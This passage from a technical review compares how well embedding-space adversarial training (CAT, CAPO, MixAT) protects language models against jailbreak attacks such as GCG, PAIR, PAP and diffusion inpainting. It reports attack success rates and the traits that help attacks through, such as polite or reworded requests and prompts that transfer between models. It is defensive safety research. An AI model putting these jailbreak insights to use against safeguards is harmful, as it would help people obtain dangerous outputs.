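Even a model that takes little computation to train can take a lot to test, because the tests need real text attacks. Dékány and colleagues estimate that running GCG on 240 HarmBench requests would take six days per model on one A100. Those 144 GPU-hours are more than R2D2's whole training run and about 11 times CAT's. They therefore left GCG out of their larger evaluation and used 40 requests elsewhere. Running GCG on 40 requests would still take about 24 hours, or $36 at the A100 price implied by their estimates, which is nearly twice the cost of training a CAT model.

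*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that it took about 36 H100 GPU-hours to train a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which rates another model's answers, against a combination of text and embedding attacks. The most demanding test, a search of up to 512 steps over token swaps, took roughly another 24 GPU-hours per model.

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest testing models with embedding attacks, which take less computation than text attacks. Across versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the loss of the embedding attack correlated almost perfectly with GCG's loss ($r=0.99$). However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only about four models were compared, and all were trained with the same method. This is too little evidence to replace the text attacks, but embedding attacks could help a developer choose which versions of a model to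 test in full. A developer comparing several radii or loss weights should plan to use most of the computation for evaluation, since every version still under consideration needs its own set of attacks.

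## How well embedding-space robustness holds against real jailbreaks

CAT takes little compute, but this is useful only if training on perturbed embeddings also protects a model against text that people can type. To measure this robustness transfer, researchers compare how often real-text attacks succeed before and after CAT. All four groups that have done this found that optimised suffixes succeeded much less often after CAT, but their results for reworded requests range from a large improvement to none.

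### The original tests

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 requests from HarmBench and scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, they used an in-context attack, which puts 64 examples of compliance before the harmful request. They scored the replies to this attack by hand because some were too garbled for the classifier. The table gives ASR in per cent before and after CAT.

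| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 42 → 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 85 → 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 97.5 → 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The published table labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but the paper's text and list of settings identify it as CAT.

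After adversarial training in embedding space, GCG's success rate fell by at least 80% on every model, and the in-context attack stopped working. The effect on PAIR varied much more between models. Against Phi-3-mini, PAIR succeeded on 16 of 40 requests both before and after training. On Mistral 7B, its successes fell from 36 to 31, a difference that could easily be chance. On Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model as Mistral 7B, they fell from 35 to 4.

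Against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on every request, and CAPO did better than CAT against PAIR on this model. Against Gemma trained with CAPO, GCG succeeded on 17.5% of requests, AutoDAN on 5% and PAIR on 12.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini as 100% robust to all the attacks they ran, but their table shows the in-context attack succeeding on 17.5% of requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. The three later studies tested only CAT, so the evidence for CAPO comes from these two small models.

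Without the perturbations, the CAPO loss gave neither Phi-3-mini nor Gemma any real protection. After training, GCG succeeded on one more request out of 40 against Phi-3-mini than before, and on one fewer against Gemma.

Two further tests favoured the trained models. The first used an attack that combines a hand-written prompt with an automated search. GPT-4o judged that the attack succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. It also failed on all 39 requests that the researchers completed for the CAT version of Zephyr. They ran the attack with the commands from its published code, so the result does not show how well a prompt designed specifically for CAT would work.

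The second test rephrased the requests politely, for example by starting with "Could you please". The researchers had noticed while chatting with the trained models that a polite request sometimes got an answer when a blunt one did not. CAT reduced the success rate of polite requests from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral 7B, from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-mini, from 52.5% to zero on Zephyr 7B and from 5% to zero on Gemma. With CAPO, the rate on Gemma rose from 5% to 10%, or from two requests to four. The true rates may be higher, because the classifier marked several harmful answers as safe.

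### Does an embedding attack predict a text attack?

Xhonneux and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation between embedding-attack loss and GCG loss on their CAPO versions of Gemma ($r=0.99$, $p=0.0075$). They concluded from this that training on embedding attacks can be a reliable substitute for training on text attacks.

The two published figures reveal how many models the correlation covers. The standard test of a correlation between $n$ pairs of values uses

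$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. With four pairs, the p-value simplifies to $1-|r|$, so a p-value of 0.0075 means that $r=0.9925$, which rounds to 0.99. With five pairs, any correlation that rounds to 0.99 would have a p-value of about 0.002 or less. With three, a p-value of 0.0075 would require a correlation above 0.9999. Only four models fit both figures, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation then runs from about 0.7 to almost 1.

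All four models are versions of the same small model, and some settings in these experiments destroyed almost all of its abilities. A model damaged this way can have a very high loss under both attacks, and one such point among four is enough to produce a correlation close to 1.

The correlation also concerns only GCG. The CAT version of Phi-3-mini resisted GCG on 95% of requests but was no better than the original model against PAIR, so even a perfect correlation with GCG's loss would be weak evidence of robustness to attacks that reword the request.

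*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. In its jailbreak tests, the success of attacks that tamper with the model, such as fine-tuning, did not clearly correlate with the success of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning attacks usually succeeded more often than prompt attacks, so their success rate could still serve as a conservative upper estimate of the success rate of prompt attacks. This is only indirect evidence about embedding attacks, since fine-tuning changes the weights rather than the input.

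### A wider range of attacks

The broadest test of CAT is in *MIXAT*, where Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, using the HarmBench classifier. The table shows percentages averaged over the six models.

| Attack | ASR before CAT | ASR after CAT | Range after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
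| None (plain request) | 40.8 | 0.8 | 0–2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 60.0 | 1.7 | 0–7.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 97.1 | 7.5 | 0–32.5 |
| GCG | 68.3 | 15.8 | 5–37.5 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 65.8 | 35.0 | 25–60 |
| TAP | 73.3 | 51.3 | 27.5–80 |
| PAIR | 86.3 | 69.6 | 55–80 |
| Worst case | 98.3 | 83.8 | 67.5–95 |

GCG succeeded on 5% to 12.5% of requests against four of the models, 20% against Llama 3.1 8B and 37.5% against Mistral 7B. An attacker who tried every method would still have succeeded on more than 80% of requests. On Llama 3 8B, CAT did not reduce PAIR's success rate, which was 67.5% before training and 70% after.

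AutoDAN's prompts and those written by people are readable, and they are among the attacks that CAT blocks best. They mostly wrap the harmful request in a long set of instructions without changing its wording. CAT is less effective against PAP, TAP and PAIR, which rewrite the request itself. It also blocked two other attacks that leave the request intact. The success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, fell from 87.5% to zero on Zephyr 7B, and that of an improved version of the in-context attack fell from 94% to zero on Llama 3 8B.

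#### How stable the figures are

To test how much results vary by chance, Dékány and colleagues attacked the public CAT version of Zephyr three times. GCG's success rate stayed between 5% and 7.5%, but PAIR's was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% across the three runs, and the worst-case ASR was 70%, 40% and 55%. PAIR's rate on the original Zephyr varied much less, from 90% to 97.5%. A single PAIR result for a CAT-trained model is therefore unreliable. The original study's 10% for the CAT version of Zephyr falls within the range of these three runs. Real attackers can also repeat an attack until it works, so the highest of the three rates is a better guide to the risk than the average.

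In a larger test of 240 requests, PAP and TAP each succeeded 38.3% of the time against the same model, and PAIR 20.8%. The worst-case attack success rate was 56.2%, even though this test left out GCG.

Quantisation may also make CAT look better than it is. Dékány and colleagues usually trained and tested Zephyr with 4-bit weights. When they did both without quantisation, the worst-case ASR rose from 67.5% to 90%, and GCG's success rate rose from 12.5% to 25%. Each figure comes from one training run, and the repeated attacks show that such differences can arise by chance. Still, anyone who plans to run a model without quantisation should test it that way.

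More training did not clearly help. A shorter CAT run on Zephyr, with 300 steps instead of 760, had a worst-case ASR of 75%. PAIR succeeded less often against the model trained for 300 steps (25%, compared with 55% at 760 steps), while PAP succeeded more often (47.5%, compared with 25%). Both differences could be noise.

#### CAT and R2D2 on different requests

PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of HarmBench requests against Zephyr trained with R2D2 and on 55% against the version that Dékány and colleagues trained with CAT. R2D2's advantage disappeared when they switched to 40 harmful requests from XSTest. The worst case in this table covers only plain requests and the three attacks shown.

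| Attack on XSTest requests, ASR (%) | No defence | R2D2 | CAT, retrained | CAT, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 60.0 | 55.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| TAP | 80.0 | 62.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| PAIR | 90.0 | 87.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Worst case | 95.0 | 95.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

R2D2 gave almost no protection against PAIR on these requests, while CAT still gave a good deal. R2D2's low PAIR figure on HarmBench may therefore depend on the type of request it was trained on. CAT was also trained on HarmBench requests, but its protection carried over better. This comparison is more informative than the HarmBench one for choosing between the two methods, because neither model was trained on requests from this source.

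#### Prompts that carry over between CAT-trained models

Dékány and colleagues also tested whether prompts written to attack one model worked on others. They concluded that attacks generally transfer less well to adversarially trained models, but prompts developed against a CAT version of Zephyr worked better on a CAT version of Llama 3 8B than on the original Llama. PAIR prompts succeeded on 45% of requests against the CAT version and TAP prompts on 47.5%, compared with 22.5% for both against the original. Prompts developed against the original Zephyr succeeded on 17.5% of requests against the CAT version of Llama.

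This suggests that CAT gives different models some of the same weaknesses, and that an attacker could develop prompts on a public CAT-trained model to use on a private one. The evidence is limited because the main comparison is between nine successes and 18 or 19 out of 40. None of the GCG suffixes developed against the CAT version of Zephyr worked on the CAT version of Llama.

### Better results against PAIR

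Fu and Wang found much stronger protection against PAIR. They trained six models with CAT for only 60 steps, then tested them on 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench. They sent each finished jailbreak prompt to the model five times, judged the replies with a HarmBench classifier and averaged the results. The table shows ASR in per cent before and after training for four of their six attacks.

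| Model | GCG | BEAST | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 81.8 → 14.4 | 39.8 → 5.8 | 64.4 → 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 65.8 → 5.0 | 49.8 → 1.0 | 56.0 → 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 18.2 → 17.2 | 30.8 → 8.0 | 24.2 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 20.8 → 4.4 | 37.6 → 0.0 | 41.8 → 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 71.6 → 21.2 | 58.5 → 0.2 | 46.2 → 15.2 |
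| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 37.2 → 11.2 | 15.4 → 0.2 | 21.0 → 4.4 |

PAIR's success rate fell on all six models, by 45% on Llama-2-7B and by 88% on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. DeepInception, which places the unaltered request in a fixed role-play scenario, almost stopped working on four models. Suffix attacks also became much less successful on most models. On Llama-2-7B, however, BEAST was about as successful as before, and the success rate of GCQ, another suffix attack, rose from 5.6% to 8.0%.

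Some of the improvement against PAIR may come from models becoming worse at answering any request. Mistral-7B's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 91% to 16%, and a model that answers ordinary requests badly will probably answer harmful ones badly too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%, and PAIR's success rate against it still fell by two-thirds.

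Averaging over five replies also gives lower figures than counting an attack as successful if any reply is harmful. On the CAT-trained Vicuna-7B, GCG's average success rate was 12.6%, but it produced at least one harmful reply for 31% of requests. For PAIR, the figures were 7.8% and 14%. Fu and Wang also gave PAIR less opportunity to succeed. They allowed it ten rounds of refinement, while *MIXAT* ran 20 parallel searches of three rounds each.

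### Natural prompts from a diffusion model

CAT's most serious failure is against inpainting, an attack in which a diffusion language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in natural-sounding prompts that could have led to it. Hu and colleagues tried this attack on two CAT-trained models, using 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark and StrongREJECT to judge the results. They also sent each unchanged request 1,000 times, and ran Best-of-N, which makes 1,000 versions of a request by scrambling words, changing capitals and altering characters. An attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table gives ASR in per cent before and after CAT.

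| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 → 4 | 92 → 9 |
| PAIR | 30 → 13 | 45 → 14 |
| Unchanged request, 1,000 replies | 33 → 0 | 27 → 0 |
| Best-of-N | 99 → 0 | 98 → 11 |
| Inpainting | 98 → 88 | 99 → 92 |
| Worst case | 100 → 88 | 100 → 93 |

The wording of Inpainting's prompts must matter, not just the number of attempts. Inpainting used a set of 1,024 prompts, but Best-of-N and the repeated plain requests had about as many attempts and failed completely on Llama 3 8B after CAT.

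Training with larger perturbations is also not enough by itself to stop jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues set effectively no limit on the perturbation radius, yet inpainting attacks still succeeded almost as often as before training.

### The pattern by type of attack

GCG and PAIR are the only attacks that all four studies used. The next table shows each study's ASR for these two attacks, in per cent, averaged over the models it trained with CAT.

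| Study | Models | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 5 | 60.0 → 7.5 | 49.0 → 28.5 |
| *MIXAT* | 6 | 68.3 → 15.8 | 86.3 → 69.6 |
| Fu and Wang | 6 | 54.1 → 14.3 | 42.3 → 9.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 | 65.5 → 6.5 | 37.5 → 13.5 |

GCG's success rate fell by 74% to 90% in every study, while PAIR's fell by 19% to 77%. The absolute rates are not comparable between studies because the judges and the number of attempts differ. The judge alone can change the rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that attacks in rarely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when the researchers searched replies for keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged the content.

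Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the judge stays the same. In three of the four studies, CAT reduced GCG's success by a larger proportion than PAIR's, and in Fu and Wang's study the two reductions were about equal. Robustness learned in embedding space therefore transfers well to optimised suffixes and to fixed templates around an unchanged request. It transfers unevenly to rewordings of the request, and it almost disappeared in the inpainting results.

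A low GCG success rate is therefore poor evidence that a CAT-trained model resists jailbreaks written in ordinary language. An evaluation should include several attacks that rewrite the request, and should run each more than once.

None of the four studies reports results for requests in encodings such as Base64. This gap matters because *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven language models and found that attacks that obscure the request had the highest overall success rate of any type. Best-of-N obscures requests to some extent, and CAT resisted it well.

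### Which models researchers have tested

The tests cover models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, but only Qwen2.5 14B and 32B have more than 8 billion. Within this range, larger models did not benefit more from CAT. In *MIXAT*, the worst-case ASR after training was 82.5% for both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, and 92.5% for Qwen2.5 14B. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* also found that model size did not predict robustness. These results give little reason to expect that scale alone would fix CAT's weakness to rewordings.

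All the tested models are open models from 2023 and 2024 that answer without first reasoning in writing. There appear to be no published tests of CAT on larger models or on reasoning models. A reasoning model might recognise a disguised request while working through it, or it might reason its way into complying. The existing results don't show which is more likely, so a developer who wants to use CAT on a reasoning model would need to run new tests.

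## Why the robustness transfers and where it stops

CAT's protection against GCG is surprising. Xhonneux and colleagues mostly set the perturbation radius at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Two token embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 141% of that length apart, or 14 to 28 times the radius. The ball around a harmful prompt then contains no other token sequence, and no perturbation inside it can add the tokens of a GCG suffix.

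An embedding attack may also fail when it is converted to text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised adversarial embeddings and then replaced them with the nearest real tokens. The attack stopped working because the replacement changed the embeddings too much. Any protection that embedding-space training gives against text attacks must therefore come from a change in the model that extends beyond the perturbation ball used in training.

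### Smoother responses near harmful prompts

CAT makes the model less sensitive to embedding perturbations in the directions that make the harmful answer more likely. If this reduced sensitivity extends to perturbations larger than those allowed in training, replacing one token with another should also have less effect. SMART and FreeLB perturbed embeddings in text classifiers for a similar purpose, and accuracy on ordinary text improved.

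This explanation is weak on its own because other tokens lie far outside the ball used in training. Suppose that after training, moving one embedding by the full radius raises the harmful answer's log-probability by at most 0.1. If the same slope continued to a token 28 radii away, swapping in that token could raise the log-probability by 2.8, making the answer 16 times as likely. An attacker can change many tokens, so to resist the attack the model would have to be much smoother outside the ball than training requires inside it. The main evidence that robustness to embedding attacks and robustness to token attacks rise together is the correlation between embedding-attack loss and GCG loss, which was measured on only about four versions of one small model.

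### A stronger tendency to refuse

CAT might also work simply because it teaches the model to refuse more often. Yu and colleagues trained the same models to refuse harmful requests, with and without adversarial perturbations during training, which helps test this explanation. The table gives ASR in per cent. In the last row, the attacker removes the refusal direction, as in ReFAT.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, no further training | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B, CAT | Gemma-7B, no further training | Gemma-7B, refusal training | Gemma-7B, CAT |
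|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 54.7 | 14.9 |
| PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 14.8 |
| AutoDAN | 77.4 | 50.1 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 72.9 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 26.2 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 |

Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against human-written jailbreaks on both models, and on Mistral-7B it worked about as well as CAT against PAIR. It barely helped against GCG, where CAT cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. CAT also has an away loss, which refusal training lacks, so the perturbations may not explain all of this difference. But when Xhonneux and colleagues removed only the embedding-space attack from CAPO, the protection against GCG disappeared.

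The models may also learn to refuse partly based on a request's grammar. Xhonneux and colleagues note that the harmful requests used for training tend to be commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" as well as "Tell me how to build a bomb", but it answered both when they began with "Could you please", and CAT-trained models sometimes behaved the same way. A model that refuses based on a request's form will resist attacks that leave the request intact, such as suffixes, better than attacks that reword it.

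In the extreme case, a model has a low attack success rate (ASR) because it refuses too much. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a variant of CAT, and the resulting model resisted every attack in their test but scored only 65% on 40 simple harmless requests.

### Shared movements inside the model

Inputs with very different text or embeddings can still produce similar activations in later layers. If text attacks and embedding perturbations both suppress the model's internal signal for refusal, training against one could protect against the other.

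The evidence about text attacks is fairly strong. Yu and colleagues found that jailbreaks mostly fail if the refusal direction keeps its usual value. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that activations align less with the refusal direction when the model processes jailbreak prompts. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that every jailbreak method tested weakened the refusal signal and strengthened a signal for agreement, though by different amounts. In one layer, however, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz strengthened the refusal signal.

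It is less clear that CAT protects models through this mechanism. If it did, CAT-trained models should be relatively robust to an attack that removes the refusal direction. CAT protected Llama-3-8B better than refusal training did, but it had almost no advantage on Mistral-7B and did much worse on Gemma-7B.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) used Casper and colleagues' code to train two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with perturbed embeddings and the other with perturbed hidden layers (latent adversarial training, or LAT). They then removed each model's refusal direction and sent it 520 harmful requests. The version trained on perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of them, compared with 20% for the original model and 17% for the LAT version.

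The researchers also measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless activations lay along a single direction. The share was 44% after embedding-space training, 49% in the original model and 54% after LAT. Embedding-space training may therefore make refusal depend slightly less on one direction. The evidence for this is modest because the model still failed to refuse most of the requests and the study covered only one base model.

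*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues that the single-direction account of refusal may be too simple. If refusal depends on several directions, embedding perturbations may affect some of them and miss others, which would fit the uneven protection against rewordings. A direct test would compare the directions in which CAT's perturbations and each text attack shift the later activations.

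### Fu and Wang's theory

Fu and Wang study the puzzle mathematically, using the same kind of simplified model as the earlier proof about suffix length. One layer of linear attention receives $N$ solved regression examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and predicts the answer for a new input $x_q$. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix $W$, which converts each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$ before the attention layer.

To model CAT's perturbations, the attacker may shift the embedding of every solved example by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ during training. To model a jailbreak suffix, it may shift only the original inputs of the last $M$ examples at test time, each by up to $\rho$.

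The training loss is too complicated to minimise exactly, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it, called a surrogate loss. With many examples in the prompt, the resulting model predicts approximately

$$\hat y_q=\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}W^\top\big(W\Lambda^2W^\top+\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda x_q,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of their variances. The radius appears only in the term with $\epsilon^2$. This term works like the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks a model's coefficients. A larger radius makes the model rely less on the examples, so tampering with some of them changes the answer less.

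Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on the risk $\mathcal{R}_{\rho,M}$, which is half the average squared error under the worst test attack:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\rho,M}\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest, and $d$ is the embedding dimension. The theorem requires $d$ to be at most the dimension of the original input. $O(\cdot)$ hides constants that do not depend on the quantities shown.

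The term $M\rho^2/N^2$ represents the test attack. If the attacker shifts 20 of 100 examples by a distance of 1, this term is only 0.002, small enough to ignore in an illustration. Without it, and with four singular values all equal to 1, the fraction is $4/(1+\epsilon^4)$. This equals 4 at radius $\epsilon = 0$ and 2 at $\epsilon = 1$. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the radius Fu and Wang used for real language models, it is 3.99998.

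The effect of a given radius depends on the size of the singular values, so a radius of 0.05 could still be useful in a real model. Uneven singular values also make the bound much larger, which is the reasoning behind the ER-CAT penalty. For example, if they are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, the fraction at radius 0 is 114 instead of 4.

### What the theory can and cannot explain

Fu and Wang conclude that their bound explains why CAT works, because the bound falls as the radius grows. But a lower upper bound does not necessarily mean a lower risk. In the proof, the final $O(1)$ term is $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is twice the risk of a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero. The bound stays above this value however large the radius is.

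The case of one-dimensional inputs shows how far the bound and the risk can diverge. Let the inputs have variance 1 and the prompt contain very many examples. If the embedding matrix is a single number $s$, the trained model multiplies the correct answer by

$$a=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

With $s=1$, this factor is 1 at radius 0 and one-half at radius 1. Suppose a test attack can shift the undefended model's answer by 50% of the correct value, giving an error of 50%. After training with radius 1, the attack can shift the answer by only 25% of the correct value, but the answer is already 50% too low without the attack, so the total error rises to 75%.

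With an attack four times as strong, training reduces the error from 200% to 150%, but always answering zero would give an error of only 100%. The fraction in Theorem 2 halves in both cases. In this example, training helps only against attacks so strong that ignoring the prompt would work better. Cases with more dimensions can be more favourable, but the theorem does not show when they are.

The bound is also harder to interpret because training can change the embedding matrix. Doubling every embedding has the same effect on the fraction as halving the radius, so training can weaken the attack by enlarging the embeddings. Fu and Wang treat a term that contains the embedding matrix as a constant when they derive the optimal solution, so the formula above is optimal only for a given matrix. If training can change the matrix freely, the surrogate loss keeps falling as the embeddings grow and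 never reaches a minimum. The mean singular value stayed nearly constant in the ER-CAT experiments, which suggests that embedding growth mattered little there.

The theory also largely avoids the original puzzle, because its inputs are continuous. Shifting an input by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. If this is no more than $\epsilon$, the training ball already contains the test attack. Real tokens can't be changed by such small amounts. Fu and Wang reply that looking up a token's embedding is also a matrix multiplication if each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This is correct, but any two different tokens are then $\sqrt2$ apart. The theorem still applies to shifts this large, though only because the model relies less on the examples.

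This mechanism plausibly explains how training on small perturbations could weaken suffix attacks, which add distracting material to an intact request. It doesn't explain how the training would protect against rewordings, because the attacker in the theorem cannot change $x_q$, the question itself. The measured results fit this pattern, with consistently good protection against GCG, a suffix attack, and uneven protection against PAIR, which rewords the request.

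The experiments add little support for the predicted effect of the radius, since the main comparison used the same radius for all six language models. Both attacks in the theory are also untargeted, unlike a jailbreak.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues start from CAT's failures and ask what its training leaves out. Ideally, training would minimise the robust risk over all prompts that lead to harmful answers:

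$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big].$$

The distribution $\tilde q$ consists of natural prompts paired with the harmful answers that follow them. In principle, one could sample from it by first drawing a harmful answer and then drawing a prompt that could have led to it. In practice, however, the trainer has only a fixed set of prompts and an imperfect search for perturbations.

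Training can therefore fall short through optimisation error, when the inner attack misses the most damaging perturbations of a training prompt, or through approximation error, when the training prompts represent too little of natural language. Hu and colleagues argue that embedding attacks reduce only the optimisation error. A model can resist strong perturbations of every training prompt and still answer a request from those prompts when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into a less common language, because the training prompts included no such versions.

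Adversarial prompts can be model-specific or data-specific. A model-specific prompt, such as a GCG suffix, exploits a weakness of one model and usually fails on others. A data-specific prompt is natural text that commonly precedes harmful answers, so it should work on many models trained on similar data. Inpainting prompts written for Llama 3 8B worked on five other models much more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did, although two of the five had been trained for robustness.

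An experiment that fixed only one of the two problems gives the clearest evidence that they are separate. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on natural prompts from a diffusion model, without perturbing the embeddings. Inpainting's success rate fell from 98% to 23%, but GCG still succeeded on 20% of requests and Best-of-N on 88%. CAT blocked GCG and Best-of-N but barely reduced Inpainting's success. The worst-case attack success rate was 88% for both models. DAT therefore applies CAT to the diffusion-generated prompts.

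The two errors are less distinct than their names suggest. Hu and colleagues' version of CAT has a radius of 10 million, so its perturbation set contains every token sequence of the same length as the training prompt. A perfect inner attack would therefore have covered many natural rewordings. The actual attack takes 20 gradient steps towards one harmful answer and reaches only a tiny part of this set. Increasing the radius can add more text to the set without making the search more likely to find it. CAT's failure against Inpainting is therefore partly an optimisation error too, though adding suitable prompts is more practical than searching the whole set.

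Giving more weight to difficult training prompts does not solve the coverage problem either. WARDEN, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves the embedding attack unchanged but weights each harmful example in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{L_i}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the example's loss under attack and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours high losses. With $\tau=1$ and losses of 1, 1 and 3, the last example gets 79% of the weight instead of a third. On Mistral-7B, one version of WARDEN reduced CAPO's average ASR from 44.1% to 20.6%, so the weighting can make better use of the data. But it cannot give weight to a prompt that is missing from the training set. The four kinds of attack in this average were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, so the result does not show whether WARDEN helps against PAIR or Inpainting.

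### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

Hu and colleagues justify training on generated prompts with a theorem about how closely they match natural ones. Let $q(x\mid\hat y)$ be the distribution of natural prompts that lead to a harmful answer, and let $p(x\mid\hat y)$ be the distribution that the diffusion model produces. The theorem assumes that the loss under attack always lies between $-B$ and $B$. Its fidelity assumption is

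$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot\mid\hat y),\,p(\cdot\mid\hat y)\big)\big]\le\eta.$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Theorem 3.1 then states that

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2B\eta,$$

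where $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk on the diffusion model's prompts.

For any one harmful answer, changing the distribution of prompts changes the average loss by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions. Averaging this bound over harmful answers proves the result. For example, if $B=5$ and $\eta=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1.

The guarantee is useful only if the fidelity assumption holds with a small $\eta$. Suppose half of the natural prompts for each harmful answer are in languages or styles that the diffusion model never produces. Then $\eta$ is at least 0.5 and the permitted gap is at least $B$, the largest possible loss. At $\eta=1$, the permitted gap is $2B$, which is trivial because any two numbers between $-B$ and $B$ differ by at most that much. Hu and colleagues show that the generated prompts are diverse and work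 on several models, but neither property establishes that $\eta$ is small.

The training also departs from the theorem. For each harmful behaviour, the researchers generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the target model. The theorem describes the diffusion model's full distribution and does not account for this selection or for the small number of prompts. It also assumes that the loss is bounded. Clipping the loss would satisfy this assumption, but the stated training objective has no clipping.

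The selection of training prompts matters in practice. Inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the best 16 prompts per behaviour and on 61% after training on the worst 16. Increasing the number of selected prompts from one to 16 reduced its success rate from 54% to 22%. Hu and colleagues interpret this reduction as support for the theorem. The reduction shows that wider coverage helps, but it is weaker evidence about natural language in general because the same technique produced both the training prompts and the test attack.

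Even perfect fidelity would not guarantee safety against a determined attacker, because the theorem is about an average over natural prompts. A style of request that accounts for one natural prompt in 10,000 has almost no effect on that average, even if it always produces a harmful answer, but an attacker who discovers the style can use it every time.

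## Combining text attacks with embedding perturbations

CAT protects well against optimised suffixes but unevenly against rewordings, while training on rewordings leaves a model vulnerable to suffixes. An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of attack. In *MIXAT*, Dékány and colleagues tried two ways of doing this and found that applying both attacks to the same prompt works much better than alternating between them.

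### Perturbing a paraphrase

Their main method, MixAT, rewrites a harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. A training step runs as follows:

1. Decide at random whether this batch will use plain harmful requests or paraphrases. By default, each has a probability of one half.
2. For a batch of paraphrases, replace each request with a version written by PAP, which uses one of 40 persuasion strategies. For example, a demand for instructions on deleting tables from a vulnerable database might become a polite question about how an ethical hacker would test for the weakness.
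3. Run CAT's ten-step attack on the embeddings of the chosen text, with a radius of 0.075.
4. Update the weights with the same toward, away and utility losses as in CAT.

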